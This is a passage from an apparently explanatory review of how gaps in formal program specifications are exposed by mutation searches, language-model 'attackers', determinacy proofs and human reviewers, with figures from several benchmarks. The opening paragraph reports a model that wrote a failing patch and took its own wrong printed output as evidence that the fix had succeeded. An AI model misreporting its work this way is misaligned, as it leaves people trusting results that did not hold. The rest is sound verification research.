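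In a separate run, the same model had to write a patch as well as a specification, and it made the same simplification. Its patch treated the oversized year like an impossible date and returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The patch stopped the crash and the specification verified, but the patch failed the hidden tests. While checking its work, the model had printed the wrong text and treated it as evidence that the fix had succeeded.

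This patch and the oversized year together are close to a witness. The verifier checks the simplified program, not the patch, but the two agree on every code that the specification can express. An attacker who tested real patches could have exposed the gap. The figure of under 6% therefore depends on how the auditors distinguished a wrong implementation from an omission. *SWE-Proof* defines the question broadly, as whether any wrong implementation can verify, but elsewhere describes it as whether the specification excludes the original bug. A stricter search would probably have moved some failures from one category to the other.

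The figure for omissions is also uncertain, because the auditors knew the correct patch and the model did not. The part of the date issue that the paper quotes describes only the crash, so a reader could not tell from it that the answer should be "0-0-0". The auditors had instructions to accept specifications that differed from the official one, but here they held the model to a choice the developers made.

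How often this happens is unclear. OpenAI says many task descriptions in the original SWE-bench were underspecified, while the tests covered only one interpretation. *SpecGuard* (2026), a study of coding tasks with conflicting requirements, reports that 51 of 349 corrupted tests on SWE-bench concern behaviour the issue never specifies. Some of the 37% to 52% may therefore be failures to guess an unstated requirement rather than to read the issue.

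Even so, the audit rejected specifications more often when the accompanying patch failed. When Claude wrote both the specification and the patch, auditors who saw neither the patches nor the test results rejected 92% of the specifications that accompanied failed patches and 51% of those that accompanied successful ones. In the run that included the date patch, 498 of the 500 submissions contained a program that verified, but 69 of those 498 came with a patch that failed the hidden tests.

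### Attacking requirements instead of functions

An attacker could look for missing coverage by starting from the task's requirements instead of the functions modeled in the specification. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build reliable checks from a written description, creates its wrong programs this way. It splits the description into separate requirements, copying each one from the original text. For each requirement, a language model then alters the correct program to violate only that requirement.

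The benchmark keeps an altered program only if it passes the existing tests and its output differs from the correct program's on a specific input. A model from a different family must also confirm that the altered program violates the intended requirement and still meets the others.

For the online shop, this method would produce one program with the wrong price on the screen and another with the wrong price on the receipt. The second would expose the missing contract for `make_receipt` if someone checked the whole program, not just the function with a contract. Finding that the specification gave the verifier nothing to check in that program would also reveal the omission.

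The method depends on a complete list of requirements, so it would miss a requirement like "0-0-0" if the description never mentions it. It also needs a correct program to alter, which is available for a benchmark but not when someone is specifying new software.

Some requirements cannot be expressed in this kind of contract. For 22 of the 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Ma and colleagues could not write a formal specification that separated the correct patch from the original code. Sixteen of those patches only moved or renamed code, and the others changed, for example, how a function is called or how it stores its data. Since the specifications describe only the values that a program computes, any that accepted the new code would also have accepted the old code.

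## How the attacks compare with human review

A person who reads a contract beside the task description can notice a missing requirement that an attack on a single function would not reveal, but can also overlook an omission that an attacker would exploit on the first try. Apparently no published trial has had people review a set of specifications while attackers worked on the same set. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks whose specifications people had reviewed before a tool tested them.

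### The same 218 specifications

The best comparison uses Dafny-Synthesis, the collection of simple tasks in which DafnyCert contradicted some of the human labels. Annotators compared each specification with the English description of its task and labelled it "strong" if it captured the intended behaviour. Silva and colleagues later obtained a certificate for each of 218 specifications, showing whether the specification allows only one output for each input or several.

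| Human label | Determinate | Underdetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 166 | 19 | 185 |
| Weak | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Total | 167 | 51 | 218 |

People had therefore flagged 32 of the 51 underdetermined specifications, or 63%. The mutation search found witnesses for 50 of them, or 98%.

This comparison favours the search because the team designed its nine extra mutation operators by studying methods from the same dataset. Eight of the 50 successes depended on these operators, so the original operators could have found at most 42 of the 51 (82%). The search found 91.6% on the VeriEquivBench specifications that were not used to choose the operators.

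The annotators were also answering a different question, which was whether a specification fitted its task, and some tasks have several right answers. Nearly all of the eight extra successes came from two operators that only change the order of elements in a list. If the task is to list the elements that two arrays share, [4,5] and [5,4] may both be right, in which case an annotator could correctly call a contract strong even though it allows either order. If all eight cases were like this and people had labelled all eight strong, people would have caught 32 of 43 weak specifications (74%), and the search would have caught 42. Silva and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 disputed tasks have only one right answer, so the annotators' true detection rate could be higher still.

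Finally, the team left out specifications that the annotators had labelled "wrong" because the program had nothing to do with the description. The table therefore omits these faults, even though the annotators caught them.

At least some of the human labels really were mistaken. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested 64 specifications from the same collection. For each of a task's three test cases, a script replaced the right output with up to five wrong ones and used Dafny to check whether the contract rejected them. The results mostly agreed with the human labels, but at least three contracts labelled "strong" were too weak:

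- One should return the elements that two arrays share, and has the same gap as the similar contract that MutDafny exposed. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it accepts [4] alone.
- One should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It requires only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for [1,4,9] it accepts 100 instead of 8.
- One should remove the elements of one array from another. It accepts an empty list every time.

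These contracts look reasonable because the correct output satisfies every clause. To notice the fault, a reader has to think of the missing clause, while an attacker can try a program that returns an empty list.

Lahiri also found that people had miscopied some of the test cases. One gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct contract failed the test. A person still had to look at the failure to see that the test was wrong.

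### A wrong specification with only one answer

The remaining disagreement in the table is over the specification that annotators had called weak but DafnyCert certified as determinate. Silva and colleagues inspected it and found that it allows only one behaviour, which is not the one in the task description, so the annotators were right to reject it.

The mutation search could not have found this fault, because it looks for a program whose output differs from the original's, and this contract allows no such program. The original program was itself wrong but satisfied the contract, and the search had no oracle to check its output against the task.

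An attack can catch a determinate but wrong contract if it has test cases with a few correct outputs. In another task in the collection, a program should remove every element that occurs more than once, so [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,4]. GPT-4 misread the task and wrote a contract for keeping one copy of each element, which requires [1,2,3,4]. The annotators caught the mistake. Lahiri's script also caught it, because the contract rejected the expected output. Someone who understands the task still has to supply the correct outputs.

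### Faults that remained after expert review

VeriContest, the benchmark from which Agrawal took contracts to weaken, provides a second comparison, because its tests came after the expert review. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of the 1,006 specifications in all:

| How they found the fault | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Expert review of contract, code and proof | 45 |
| Running postconditions on wrong outputs | 60 |
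| Reading the postconditions that the tool could not run | 13 |
| Review of preconditions by two experts | 14 |

The tool could run 854 of the postconditions. Testing these with wrong outputs, many of them from deliberately broken programs, exposed 60 faults in postconditions that experts had already approved. Even if all 45 faults from the first review were in these postconditions, the experts had caught only 45 of the 105 known faults, or 43%. The tests' detection rate is unknown because nobody ran them on the 45 faulty contracts before they were corrected.

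The tool could not run the other 152 postconditions, so two experts read them closely and found 13 (8.6%) incomplete. The tests found a slightly lower share, 7.0%, among the postconditions the tool could run. The 152 contracts were generally for harder problems and may have contained more faults, but the result suggests that reviewers who focus on the postcondition can find faults that a broader review misses.

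Having a second expert helped considerably. The two experts gave the same verdict on 131 of the 152 postconditions and disagreed on 21, which included ten of the 13 faults. Because only one expert rejected each of those ten, a single expert would on average have caught five of them, plus the three on which they agreed, or 8 of the 13. For preconditions, the experts disagreed on only 13 of 1,006, and all 13 needed correction.

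In one disputed case, a program must use up all the tomato and cheese slices it is given by making large and small burgers, or return an empty list if that is impossible. With 16 tomato slices and 7 cheese slices, the right answer is one large burger and six small ones. The contract allowed a two-number answer only when a solution existed, but did not require one whenever a solution existed, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. One of the two experts initially accepted this contract, although an attacker who tried trivial programs would probably have found the flaw immediately.

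### How well people read formal specifications

A controlled experiment suggests that the difficulty is general. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to decide whether specifications would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture-the-flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating how quantities must behave over time.

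Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while random guessing between "valid" and "invalid" would average 50%. They also tended to approve what they read, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on the invalid ones that a reviewer is supposed to catch.

The 45% figure does not transfer directly to contracts in Dafny or Verus. Only some participants knew formal methods, and constraints on behaviour over time may be harder to picture than a relation between one input and one output. Still, Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the common belief that people can readily interpret formal specifications.

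A person can also read a formula correctly as English and be wrong about what it means to the machine. Wang and colleagues encountered this when they built AUXSPEC, whose Lean contracts state each postcondition in two forms, one for reading and one for running. One of the team compared 300 problems with their descriptions, and the team separately tried to prove that the two forms of each postcondition agreed. They found 14 faulty specifications:

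- The reader alone found nine. In these, the two forms agreed with each other but not with the task.
- The reader and the proof attempts both found three.
- The proof attempts alone found two.

One of the last two contained a clause meant to require that, for every position i below n, A holds exactly when B holds. Lean instead parsed it as "for every i, the statement 'if i is below n, then A' holds exactly when B holds". When i is not below n, the inner statement is automatically true, so the clause requires B to hold there as well. As a result, the contract rejected every output, though its text looked right.

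These proof attempts show that two formal statements can agree completely and still both misstate the task. The attempts were not attacks, however, and a wrong program might have exposed some of the nine faults that only the reader found.

### What a reader has to settle

Human reviewers can find some faults that an attack cannot exploit. Experts found ten errors in 100 AUXSPEC contracts, all in preconditions that allowed too many inputs. Three contracts, for example, did not limit inputs to those whose answer would fit in a 32-bit integer. A wider precondition may cause the verifier to reject a correct program, but it cannot help a wrong one pass. Random tests also missed these errors because they rarely produced an input on the boundary of the missing constraint.

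A machine can find some over-restrictive contracts if it has a correct program to compare them with. One of the attacks in *SWE-Proof* searches for inputs on which the specification disagrees with the repaired code. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building whole verified repositories, has agents look for proofs that the official program violates a specification, that no program can satisfy it, or that it contradicts another specification. GPT-5.5 proved that three specifications for a key-value store were impossible to satisfy. The specifications were supposed to hold for any way of comparing keys, and the model used a comparison that did not behave like an ordering.

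Such a proof shows that something is wrong but not how to fix it. In another case from *Vero*, some specifications for bitmasks lacked a condition on their inputs. The first proposed repair copied a length condition from related specifications. A second auditor rejected it, and the team instead gave all four specifications the same condition, requiring the values to be representable. Either repair might have stopped the counterexample, but someone had to decide which inputs the functions should handle.

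When a specification allows more than one output, such as two orders for the same list, a witness can show this, but a person has to decide whether the difference matters to the user. If the task description doesn't settle the question, only whoever wants the software can. A person also has to notice requirements that the specification omits entirely, unless someone has already listed them for the attacker.

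Human reviewers can be unreliable even on questions that require human review. Many tests that reject valid solutions remained in SWE-bench Verified after human screening, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem in SWE-bench Pro. An automated pipeline judged 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and human annotators judged 34.1% broken. A separate project revised 102 of the tasks, 75 of them because the tests required particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task never mentioned. Formal contracts can be over-restrictive in the same ways as these tests.

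### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may do better if they judge what a specification allows in a particular case. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a study of TiCoder, a tool that applies this idea to ordinary code. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, and TiCoder searches for inputs on which their outputs differ. It turns these inputs into test cases, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each.

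Suppose a user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. If the user rejects the test, the result should not contain repeats, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep them.

In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it, and they reported a lower mental workload when using it. The study was small, and the developers were judging programs, not formal contracts. TiCoder also discards programs that conflict with the user's answers, so the improvement may not come entirely from seeing examples.

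A witness from DafnyCert could provide the same kind of question, since it also contains an input on which two programs disagree. For the ladder task, the question could be, "If the only rung is at height 463 and a person can climb 1 unit at a time, may the answer be 0?" A reviewer could answer no without knowing Dafny. The answer "undefined" would also be useful, because it would distinguish a variation that the task permits from an error.

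This kind of review covers only the examples someone has chosen. A person who correctly rejects 0 for one ladder has not checked whether the contract handles ladders with several rungs, or whether its precondition excludes ladders it should include.

### Does a witness improve the review?

No controlled study seems to have compared reviewers who see a witness with reviewers who do not. The closest is a small audit in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026). It used 12 short programming tasks, each with a clean version and a version with a planted defect. All 24 versions passed verification. An expert from the research team inspected the requirements, the changes and concrete evidence of the defects, including counterexamples and wrong programs. The expert agreed with every proposed label and took about five minutes per pair.

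This shows that a person can check such evidence quickly. But the expert knew the proposed labels in advance, and nobody reviewed the same tasks without the evidence. Only three of the 12 defects were weak postconditions.

Other reviews offer indirect support. When Amaral and colleagues examined mutants that had passed verification, they had no inputs showing how the mutants behaved, and 50 of the 284 cases remained unclear. The AUXSPEC reviewers backed every error they reported with a concrete input. The two reviewers agreed on all 20 contracts they both read, including the same two errors. The VeriContest experts had to write down a reason for each verdict and initially agreed on 86.2% of the difficult postconditions. The contracts and reviewers differed between studies, so requiring a concrete input may not explain the better agreement. However, a concrete input does make a disagreement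 easier to resolve, because both reviewers can work out what should happen on that input.

A witness may also distract a reviewer from the rest of the contract. A reviewer who sees that an empty list passes might add a clause about length and approve the contract, even though it could still accept a list with the wrong elements. None of these studies measured that effect.

### Cost and the order of work

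Automated searches are cheap enough to run on every contract, as these approximate costs show:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| DafnyCert's automatic search | 53 seconds of processing per method |
| Claude agent on the methods DafnyCert could not certify | $0.27 and 73 seconds per method |
| Expert review in VeriContest | 7 minutes per problem |
| Expert review of planted defects, with evidence shown | 5 minutes per pair of versions |
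| Examining surviving mutants by hand, without inputs | 1.7 minutes per mutant |

Reading DafnyCert's 3,910 methods at seven minutes each would take about 456 hours, compared with 58 hours of processing for the automatic search. At a wage of $60 an hour, reading a method would cost $7, about 26 times as much as the agent. The comparison is rough because the VeriContest experts also checked the code and the proof. DafnyCert needs an existing verified program to mutate, while a person, or a language model that writes its own wrong programs, can start as soon as the contract exists.

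*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes running automated checks before a person opens a change. The checks look for escape hatches, confirm that at least one input satisfies the precondition, and insert bugs into the program to see whether its proof fails. A separate agent also writes test cases from the English request, and the contract must agree with them. The human reviewer then reads only the specification. Hickey reports that a public Lean project already uses such checks every day, but has not yet measured how they affect review accuracy.

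The proposal requires the proof to fail for every inserted bug. This rule would block good contracts, because equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, pass even a perfect contract. It would be better to show the reviewer only mutants that come with an input on which their output differs from the original's.

Hickey estimates that reading specifications alone would reduce the work of review by more than 90%. That depends on contracts being much shorter than programs, which is not always true. In VeriContest, the median contract has 26 lines and the median program has 33, so reading the contract instead of the code would save only about a fifth of the lines. The median proof has 94 lines, so the saving is much larger if the reviewer would otherwise read the proof as well.

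Attacking contracts before human review saves little reading, because a person still has to read the ones that survive. The VeriContest experts reviewed 915 problems in the main phase, which at seven minutes each comes to about 107 hours. If each of the 60 contracts that later failed a test needed another full review, running the tests first would have saved only seven hours. The experts had approved all 60, so catching flaws that reviewers miss is a stronger reason to attack first.

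A repaired specification needs both the attacks and human review again. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), which uses automated probes to compare written requirements with existing software, found that 5 of 30 edits to the requirements introduced incorrect claims. Those requirements are in prose, but repairs to a formal contract can introduce incorrect claims too. Rerunning an old attack takes little human time, so it makes sense to do that before asking someone to read the new version.

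## How the cases differ and what an unsuccessful search shows

The searches in the earlier sections differ in who wrote the wrong programs, what the attacker could see, and how the investigators knew a program was wrong.

| Case | Source of candidates | What the attacker saw | Oracle for "wrong" | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | people, then random mutation | specification, code and proof | people's view of what users expect | natural |
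| IronSpec | people following automatic flags | specification, code and proof | people's judgement | natural, with planted ones in small examples |
| AlphaVerus | a language model | the contract alone | none | natural |
| DafnyCert, by Silva and colleagues | mutation rules | contract and a verified program | the original program's output | natural |
| Weakened Verus contracts, by Agrawal | four language models | English description, contract and examples of wrong behaviour | the removed requirement and official test cases | planted |
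| *VeriScale* | a language model | contracts written by other models | a reference implementation | natural, with planted ones as a fallback |
| *SWE-Proof* | language-model agents | issue, code and specification, but not the correct patch | hidden tests | natural |

Estimating a detection rate requires knowing which weak specifications the attacker missed. Agrawal removed a requirement from every contract, so every failed attack was a miss. Silva and colleagues later used certificates to identify the 268 underdetermined specifications their search had missed. The other cases have no such count, apart from IronSpec's few small examples.

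### From a failed search to a probability

Let w be the probability that a specification is weak before the search, and let d be the detection rate. A weak specification survives the search with probability 1 − d. If the search never breaks a good specification, the chance that a survivor is weak is

w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 specifications are weak, so w = 0.3. Attackers who succeed as often as Agrawal's best ones (d = 0.59) would break 177 of them, leaving 123 weak specifications among 823 survivors, or about 15%. At DafnyCert's rate (d = 0.919), about 24 weak specifications would remain among 724 survivors, or about 3%.

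The answer depends at least as much on w, which varies widely between collections. In Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of the 218 specifications were underdetermined. In VeriEquivBench, 3,272 of 3,692 were. If we treat those shares as w, the same failed search leads to very different conclusions:

| Share weak before the search | Still weak after a failure, d = 0.59 | Still weak after a failure, d = 0.919 |
|---|---|---|
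| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 23% (as in Dafny-Synthesis) | 11% | 2% |
| 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 89% (as in VeriEquivBench) | 76% | 39% |

Repeating the search helps less than it would if the two searches were independent. When Agrawal repeated the whole set of runs, the second set succeeded in only 11 of the 59 cases where the first had failed. Together the two sets broke 96 of 144 cases, a combined detection rate of 67%, which would leave 12.5% of the survivors weak. An independent second search would find 59% of the 123 weak specifications that remained after the first, and by the formula only about 7% of the survivors would still be weak. Most of what the first search missed was hard for that method to find, so the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of attack.

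After a failed search, a specification can even seem more likely to be underdetermined than before. DafnyCert's proof attempt and its search both failed on 340 methods, and 268 of those (79%) turned out to be underdetermined. The proof step had already removed most of the determinate specifications, so few were left among the 340.

### Why neither rate carries over to new specifications

Agrawal's 59% is an average over tasks whose success rates ranged from 2 in 12 to 11 in 12. With w = 0.3, a failed search would leave a 26% chance that a new specification is weak if it resembled the hardest task, and a 3% chance if it resembled the easiest. Success rates varied less across the four attacking models, from 50% for Qwen3-Coder to 69% for Claude Sonnet 5, which correspond to remaining chances of 18% and 12%. All four were told that every contract had a gap.

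DafnyCert's 91.9% measures how often the search recognises an *underdetermined* specification. The search cannot find specifications that are determinate but wrong. Suppose 60 of the 300 weak specifications in the example have this fault. The search would find 91.9% of the other 240 and none of the 60, so 79 of the 779 survivors would be weak. That is about 10%, three times the earlier figure. The 91.9% also comes from small benchmark methods whose original programs verified.

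How a search failed also affects what the failure shows. For 107 of the 268 specifications that DafnyCert missed, it never found an input that satisfied the precondition. Without one, it could not have detected a disagreement between two programs, however loose the contract was, so these failures are no evidence that the contracts are good. Some of the language models' failures were equally uninformative. When Agrawal used a small tool to close missing brackets and strip surrounding text from the answers, the number of successful runs without feedback rose from 85 to 91, so six contracts had survived because of formatting errors.

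A report of a failed search should therefore include how many candidates verified and how many valid inputs they ran on. Developers can also estimate a detection rate by removing requirements from contracts like their own and checking how often the search finds a wrong program that satisfies the weakened contract. This estimate will probably be too high, because a missing clause is often easier to spot than a subtly wrong one, but it comes from the right kind of program.

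### What a proof adds

DafnyCert's other result is a proof that the contract allows only one output for each valid input. The proof covers every valid input, so it has no detection rate and doesn't depend on how many wrong programs anyone tried or how inventive they were. *SWE-Proof* similarly distinguishes verifying a patch, which rules out any violating input, from auditing one, which only looks for such an input.

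The one permitted output may still be wrong, as with the `remove_front` contract that made programs drop the last element. But the proof makes this fault much easier to find, because a single correct example shows whether the contract is right for that input. For [3,1,2], the correct output is [1,2] but the contract allows only [3,1], so the contract is wrong. A loose contract can allow the correct output and still allow many wrong ones. Because a determinate contract allows exactly what its verified program computes, every ordinary test of the program also tests the contract.

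This proof is impossible when a task has several right answers, but a verifier can compare the contract with a trusted one instead. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues write P and Q for the precondition and postcondition of a new contract, and P₀ and Q₀ for those of a reference contract. They ask Verus to prove two statements:

P₀ ⟹ P and Q ⟹ Q₀.

If both hold, the new contract covers every input the reference covers and accepts no output the reference rejects. The reference may allow several outputs for the same input, such as a list with its elements in any order.

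Their results show that a contract can pass a finite set of tests without being proved correct. Of the verified contracts that passed every test on sample inputs and outputs, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to their references. The other 36.8% are not necessarily faulty, because a proof can fail even when the contracts are equivalent. Verus may time out, or the two postconditions may differ only on inputs that neither contract covers. A failed proof is a reason to inspect a contract, but showing that the contract is weak requires a concrete wrong output that it accepts.

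### When the author and the attacker make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that the attacker would recognise a wrong program. That assumption fails if the attacker has misread the task in the same way as the specification's author.

In the previous section's example, the task was to drop every list element that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 wrote a contract for keeping one copy of each element. Lahiri presents a program that keeps one copy as a language model's typical response to the request "remove duplicates". A similar model searching for wrong programs that satisfy GPT-4's contract would therefore probably classify those programs as correct, and could make a thousand attempts without reporting the fault.

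If half of the 300 weak specifications come from misreadings that the attacker also makes, and it catches none of those but 59% of the rest, about 212 weak specifications would remain among 912 survivors, or 23% instead of 15%. Nobody has measured the real proportion, and it may well be lower than half, because many faults are slips on tasks that the model interpreted correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex could solve most of the *Verus-SpecGym* problems for which it had written a faulty contract. A model that omits a clause when writing a specification may still find the omission when attacking it.

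The specification's author can also copy a mistake from existing code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models the English requirements and 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests, without saying that the programs were wrong. The models had to write contracts for Frama-C, a verifier for C. A contract that follows the requirement should make verification fail, since the program does not meet that requirement.

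The models produced 1,730 contracts with valid syntax, and 185 of them verified on the incorrect program. The team automatically classified 74 of these as too weak to expose the error and 111 as "misled", meaning that the contract described what the faulty program did. GPT-5.5 wrote the fewest contracts that verified on an incorrect program (33), but 27 of them were misled. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human labels, but when people classified a sample of 150 contracts, they also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

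One of the study's tasks, for example, is to count the cells in a rhombus of order n. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the neighbouring cells, giving 1, 5, 13 and so on. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, and GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the postcondition when it saw only the code. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, a copied contract would have required the answer 5 for a rhombus of order 1. Dafny or Frama-C could verify the program, a determinacy proof would succeed, and no mutation of the program could reveal the fault. An attacker would have to go back to the requirement and notice that the answer should be 1.

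Repeated repair did not reliably correct such contracts. With a two-stage prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote contracts that verified for 110 of 500 correct programs, and up to three rounds of repair raised this to 166. On the incorrect programs, the number of contracts that followed the requirement fell from 256 to 251. That drop means little by itself, but repair brought no gain like the one on correct programs. When the code may be wrong, it seems safer to give the attacker the requirement and the contract without the code, much as *SWE-Proof* withholds the correct patch.

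### Writing the specification twice

If separately written specifications agree, they may be right, or they may contain the same error. Dai and colleagues show how easily specifications can share an error. The task is to return the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For [6,0,1,2,3], the answer is 1. A language model wrote 30 specifications for it. The most common version, which 8 of the 30 shared, accepted −1 for every list, and only 5 were correct. A vote would therefore choose a specification that a program could satisfy by always returning −1.

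To make shared errors less likely, Dai and colleagues have the model write the specification in two specially built languages:

1. The model writes several draft specifications in ordinary logical notation.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and turns the fragments into the vocabulary of two small languages. Each language can express every draft, but a draft has a differently shaped structure in each, so the model cannot convert one version into the other by swapping words.
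3. The model writes the specification separately in both languages.
4. A solver compares the results, and the system accepts a specification only if it can prove that two versions are equivalent.

This only partly reduced shared errors. On one benchmark, two incorrect specifications in ordinary notation had the same meaning 25.2% of the time, compared with 21.9% for pairs from the two languages. On a harder benchmark, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The system accepted a specification for only 30% of tasks on the first benchmark and 9% on the second. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 44% and 69% of the accepted specifications passed every check against correct and incorrect outputs. The rest failed even though two versions had agreed. One likely reason for the remaining errors is that the specifications in both languages came from the same drafts. In most cases where the system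 accepted a wrong specification, none of the drafts had been right.

Both versions came from the same model, so the study does not show whether a second model would help more. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that different models also make correlated errors. Sion and April found no further benefit from switching to another provider's model, but their result is less relevant here because they planted the faults themselves. The faults did not come from a misreading that one model might share and another avoid.

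A direct test would have several models write contracts for the same tasks and have each model attack all of them, including its own. If shared misreadings matter, each model should miss more faults in its own contracts than other models miss in them. *VeriScale* includes part of this design, since GPT-5.3-Codex attacked contracts by six models, two of which were earlier OpenAI models. But with only one attacker, a low success rate against the OpenAI contracts could just mean that those contracts were better.

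### Who decides that a program is wrong

A verifier can confirm that a program meets its contract, but not that the contract expresses what the user wanted. Lahiri argues that the user is the only real oracle for a specification. *SWE-Proof* likewise accepts that no proof can connect a formal specification to an informal request, and relies on the issue, the developers' tests and the correct patch as evidence of intent.

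Researchers could label programs as wrong in these experiments because they had such evidence in advance, for example the requirement that Agrawal had removed or the reference implementation in *VeriScale*. Someone specifying new software usually has neither.

An attack needs less evidence when the wrong program is cruder. The encryption program that returned the same byte for every message was obviously wrong, but rejecting a program that breaks ties the wrong way takes more knowledge of the task. Without an oracle, attacks can therefore still find the most obvious gaps in a specification, but a human reviewer has to judge the subtler candidates.

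An oracle can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference contracts in *VerusEval*, selected 61 for review, and found likely defects in 36. One reference lacked a guarantee, and 11 generated contracts had failed to match it. After the team restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the corrected reference. Those 10 had failed to match the original only because they were stricter.

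The same thing can happen when an existing program serves as the oracle. If the program has a bug, a mutant that happens to fix it will produce a different output. DafnyCert would correctly report that the contract allows both outputs, but a developer who assumed the original was right would treat the mutant's correct output as an error and might tighten the contract to exclude it.

### Tasks with several right answers

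Silva and colleagues point out that when a task has only one right answer for each input, two programs that satisfy the contract but give different outputs for the same input prove that the contract is weak. Different outputs don't prove this if the task allows several right answers, because both programs may be correct.

Suppose that 30% of specifications are weak, that a search detects 91.9% of them, and that it also finds harmless differences in one in five good specifications. Among 1,000 specifications, it would flag about 276 weak ones and 140 good ones, so a third of its reports would be false alarms. It would leave 24 weak specifications and 560 good ones unflagged, so a specification would have a 4% chance of being weak after a failed search, close to the earlier 3%. False alarms therefore weaken the evidence from a successful search far more than the evidence from a failed one.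 The one-in-five rate is only illustrative, and the real rate depends on how often the tasks leave a choice open.

Lahiri's method tests a contract on changed outputs, some of which may still be correct, so it scores the fraction that the contract rejects and does not require it to reject them all. This is reasonable for comparing contracts, but if a contract rejects 90% of the changed outputs, the score does not show whether the ones it accepts are valid alternatives or wrong answers. A full reference contract or a checker that recognises every valid answer can distinguish the two, if someone has written one.

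Sometimes the description leaves the answer open. One task used by Dai and colleagues asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but does not say what to do when the second word is empty. Of 22 usable specifications that a model wrote in ordinary notation, 13 required the answer "true" in that case and only 2 required "false". In one of the two special languages, 8 of 10 specifications required "false", and in the other all 10 required "true". The benchmark's answer is "true", but a reader could defend either. If an attacker produced a program that returned "false", this would not show that the contract is wrong, but it would show that the user has to decide which answer is intended.

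If the user has no preference, the contract should continue to allow both answers. Adding a clause just to stop the search from flagging the difference can make the contract too restrictive. For example, if the task is to sort words by length, requiring words of equal length to be in alphabetical order would make the contract nearly determinate, but a correct program that kept those words in their original order would then fail verification.
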